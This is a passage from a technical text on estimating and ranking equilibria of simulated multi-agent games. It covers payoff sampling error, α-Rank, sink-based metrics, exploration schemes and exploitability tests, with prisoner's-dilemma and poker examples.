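In their poker example, PSRO had produced a three-by-three table for Leduc poker, a game with six cards and payoffs between −13 and 13. Estimating all 18 payoffs to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 886,000 plays per cell. (The printed formula leaves out a factor of 2 and would give about 793,000.) Tuyls and colleagues had used 100 plays, which guarantee only an error below 4.7. That is much larger than the gap at the equilibrium they found, where player 1's policy earned 0.45 more than its second-best policy.

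Errors matter most when they reverse the order of two payoffs, because that order sets the direction of an arrow in the graph of replies. In the dilemma, CD yields 5 against a reciprocating partner and DD yields 2.8. If the estimates for one agent reverse this order, mutual reciprocation gains an outgoing arrow and is no longer an equilibrium. All 16 joint policies then lead to mutual defection.

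The number of plays needed to avoid this depends on the size of the gap:

| | β = 0.9 | β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of CD against CD | 5 | 1.429 |
| Payoff of DD against CD | 2.8 | 1.371 |
| Plays per cell for a 1% chance of reversing this comparison | about 12 | about 4,400 |
| Plays per cell to guarantee every best reply in the table with 95% confidence | about 6,600 | about 322,000 |

The third row uses the actual variance of the payoffs and a normal approximation. The last row uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst possible noise, and covers all 32 payoffs at once. The values in both rows rise steeply near β = 0.625, where the cooperative equilibrium disappears. A simulation is most likely to give the wrong equilibria when the game is close to such a threshold.

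Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, prove a similar bound for getting every arrow right, where the number of plays grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap. The bound requires that no two compared payoffs are equal. The dilemma doesn't meet this condition, because CD and DC both have a payoff of 15 against CC, and more sampling can't resolve a tie. The strict best reply graph isn't affected, because DD has a higher payoff against CC than either.

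Spreading plays evenly over the table is wasteful if some comparisons are easy. Rowland and colleagues' adaptive method keeps a list of unresolved comparisons, simulates only cells that appear in one, and removes a comparison when the two confidence intervals no longer overlap. In a soccer game with ten trained agents, there were 900 comparisons, and the strict versions used their entire budget of 100,000 plays. When very high confidence was required, some used most of the budget on a few close comparisons and left many other arrows wrong. Requiring less confidence in each arrow produced fewer errors overall. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, choose the next cell by how much a play there is expected to reveal about the final ranking.

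According to *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022), if the estimated payoffs are accurate, every true equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated table, and every approximate equilibrium of the estimated table is an approximate equilibrium of the true one. But *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out that the payoff of the worst equilibrium can still be far off. In the dilemma, errors of just over 0.7 could make CD look better than DD against a defector. Mutual defection would then not be an equilibrium of the estimated table, and the worst equilibrium would seem to pay 5 instead of 0.

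### Ranking policies when best replies cycle

A chess-style rating gives each policy one number, so it can't describe a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, rank joint policies by how often an evolutionary process visits them. They imagine a population of m individuals for each agent, all with the same policy. Now and then one individual switches to another policy, which either spreads through its population or dies out. If the new policy changes the payoff by g, it takes over with probability

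(1 − e^(−αg)) / (1 − e^(−αmg)),

or 1/m if g is 0. The number α sets how strongly payoffs matter. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a policy that gains 2.2 takes over with probability 0.20, and one that loses 2.2 with probability 0.000004.

These probabilities define a Markov chain over the joint policies, in which every possible switch by a single agent is equally likely to be tried. The chain can reach any joint policy from any other, so the long-run share of time it spends at each one is well defined, and these shares give the ranking. When α is very large, the chain follows switches that don't lower the switching agent's payoff and ends in the sinks of the graph formed by those switches. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. Computing the ranking takes time polynomial in the number of joint policies, whereas finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

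In the dilemma reduced to CD and DD, with m = 50 and α = 0.1, the chain spends 98% of its time at mutual reciprocation and 2% at mutual defection. Raising α pushes the first share towards 100%, because an agent loses 2.2 by leaving mutual reciprocation and only 1.4 by leaving mutual defection. Another method for large α treats it as infinite and gives every harmful switch the same tiny probability. The sizes of the losses then don't matter, and the chain spends half its time at each equilibrium. Reports of α-rank results for games with several sinks should therefore state which method was used.

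*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies α-rank to games that unfold over time. In the keep-or-send game, α-rank gives each of the four joint policies a 25% share when α is large. This describes the cycle fairly but does not help to choose between the policies.

Yan and colleagues prefer strict best replies to α-rank's better replies, because a best reply is what single-agent reinforcement learning looks for. They give each joint policy a performance, which is a weighted average of the agents' payoffs, and then score whole sinks:

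- The cycle-based metric is the average performance over the worst cycle in the sink.
- The memory-based metric is the average performance over the worst path of m joint policies in the sink, for a chosen length m.

Joint policies outside every sink score 0. The metrics use the worst case because best replies may follow any path within a sink. With equal weights, the four joint policies of the keep-or-send game have performances of 5, 7.75, 3 and 1.75, in cycle order. The cycle-based metric is their average, 4.375. With m = 2, the memory-based metric is 2.375, the average of the last two.

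These scores rank joint policies, but an entrant in a competition controls only its own policy. For two-player symmetric games, Yan, Zhang and colleagues therefore draw graphs whose nodes are single policies. In one graph, an arrow leads from each policy to each of its best replies, and the policies in the sinks are the preferred entries. In the dilemma, these are CD and DD. In the other graph, an arrow leads from one policy to another if the second does at least as well as the first against some opponent. All four policies of the dilemma then form one sink, so the graph excludes none of them, but only because CD and DC tie against CC. In a simulated table, random error would break the tie. If CD came out ahead, the preferred entries would again be only CD and DD.

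### Learning that favours the best sink

Plain best replies end in whichever sink they reach first. Yan and colleagues add random exploration that becomes rarer as payoffs improve, so that the agents leave bad sinks more easily than good ones. The system remembers the last m joint policies and their payoffs. At each phase:

1. It averages the performance of the joint policies in memory and converts the average into an exponent κ, which rises steeply with performance.
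2. It sets the exploration probability to ε^κ, where ε is a small number. High performance therefore means little exploration.
3. It picks one agent at random. That agent trains a best reply to the others' present policies, or with the exploration probability draws a random policy instead. Each other agent keeps its policy, or with the same probability draws a random one.
4. If any agent explored, the system simulates the new joint policy to estimate its payoffs.
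5. It updates the memory. If the present joint policy is a pure equilibrium, the system records it again. If not, it records the new joint policy, provided that the selected agent's payoff rose. With the exploration probability, it ignores these rules and records the new joint policy anyway.

Yan and colleagues prove that as ε goes to zero, only joint policies from the sink with the highest metric remain in memory with positive probability, wherever the agents start. For the cycle-based metric, the proof assumes that:

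- payoffs are not negative and have a known upper limit;
- one sink is strictly the best, with a known minimum lead over the others;
- the memory is long enough;
- κ grows fast enough, at a rate that depends on the number of agents and sinks;
- every trained best reply is correct.

The memory-based metric needs no payoff limit and works with a memory of any length. If the lead of the best sink is unknown, the method still reaches a sink whose metric is within any chosen tolerance of the best.

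In the dilemma, adding 1 to every reward makes all payoffs non-negative. Mutual defection then gives a payoff of 10 and mutual reciprocation 15. One valid choice is a memory of 60 joint policies and κ = 4^(x/4), where x is the average performance in memory. With ε = 0.9, the agents explore with probability 3.4% at mutual defection and about 5 in a billion at mutual reciprocation. They need roughly 3,500 phases to move from defection to cooperation, and in practice they will never move back.

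That is better than ordinary best replies, which end in defection from three quarters of random starts and stay there. But escaping defection depends on an agent drawing CD by chance, which is likely with four policies and very unlikely with a million. The system also has to see every agent's payoffs and know the number of sinks, or an upper limit on it. Yan and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method tolerates imperfect training and noisy payoffs.

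### Testing an equilibrium of the small table

In an equilibrium of an empirical game, no agent gains much by switching to another policy in the table, but an agent might gain a lot by switching to one outside it. Suppose the table for the dilemma included only CC and DC. DC has a higher payoff than CC against both, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to play DC, with a payoff of 5 each. In the full game, an agent could switch to DD and get 17.2.

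Checking every alternative policy is infeasible in larger games. The practical test is to freeze the policies of all agents except one, train that agent from scratch, and see whether its payoff increases. Littman used challengers in the soccer game to run this kind of test. Timbers and colleagues, in a 2020 paper on learning best replies in large games, called the measure approximate exploitability.

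The test can only show that a joint policy is not an equilibrium. If the new policy earns 2 more than the agent's current one, then, apart from sampling error, the agent can gain at least 2 by switching, and the joint policy is not an equilibrium. If the new policy earns no more, either no better policy exists or the training failed to find one. Several training runs with different starting points and methods make that failure less likely. The highest of several noisy results tends to be too high, so the analyst should then measure the best new policy on fresh plays.

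The test result also depends on which policies the new learner can represent. In the keep-or-send game, no stationary deterministic policy improves on the mixed equilibrium of the payoff table, but a policy with memory does, because the opponent draws one policy and keeps it. PSRO trains against opponents that do the same, so a solution that passes the test with a memoryless learner may still fail with one that has memory. If the deployed agents will face opponents with memory, the learner in the test needs memory too.
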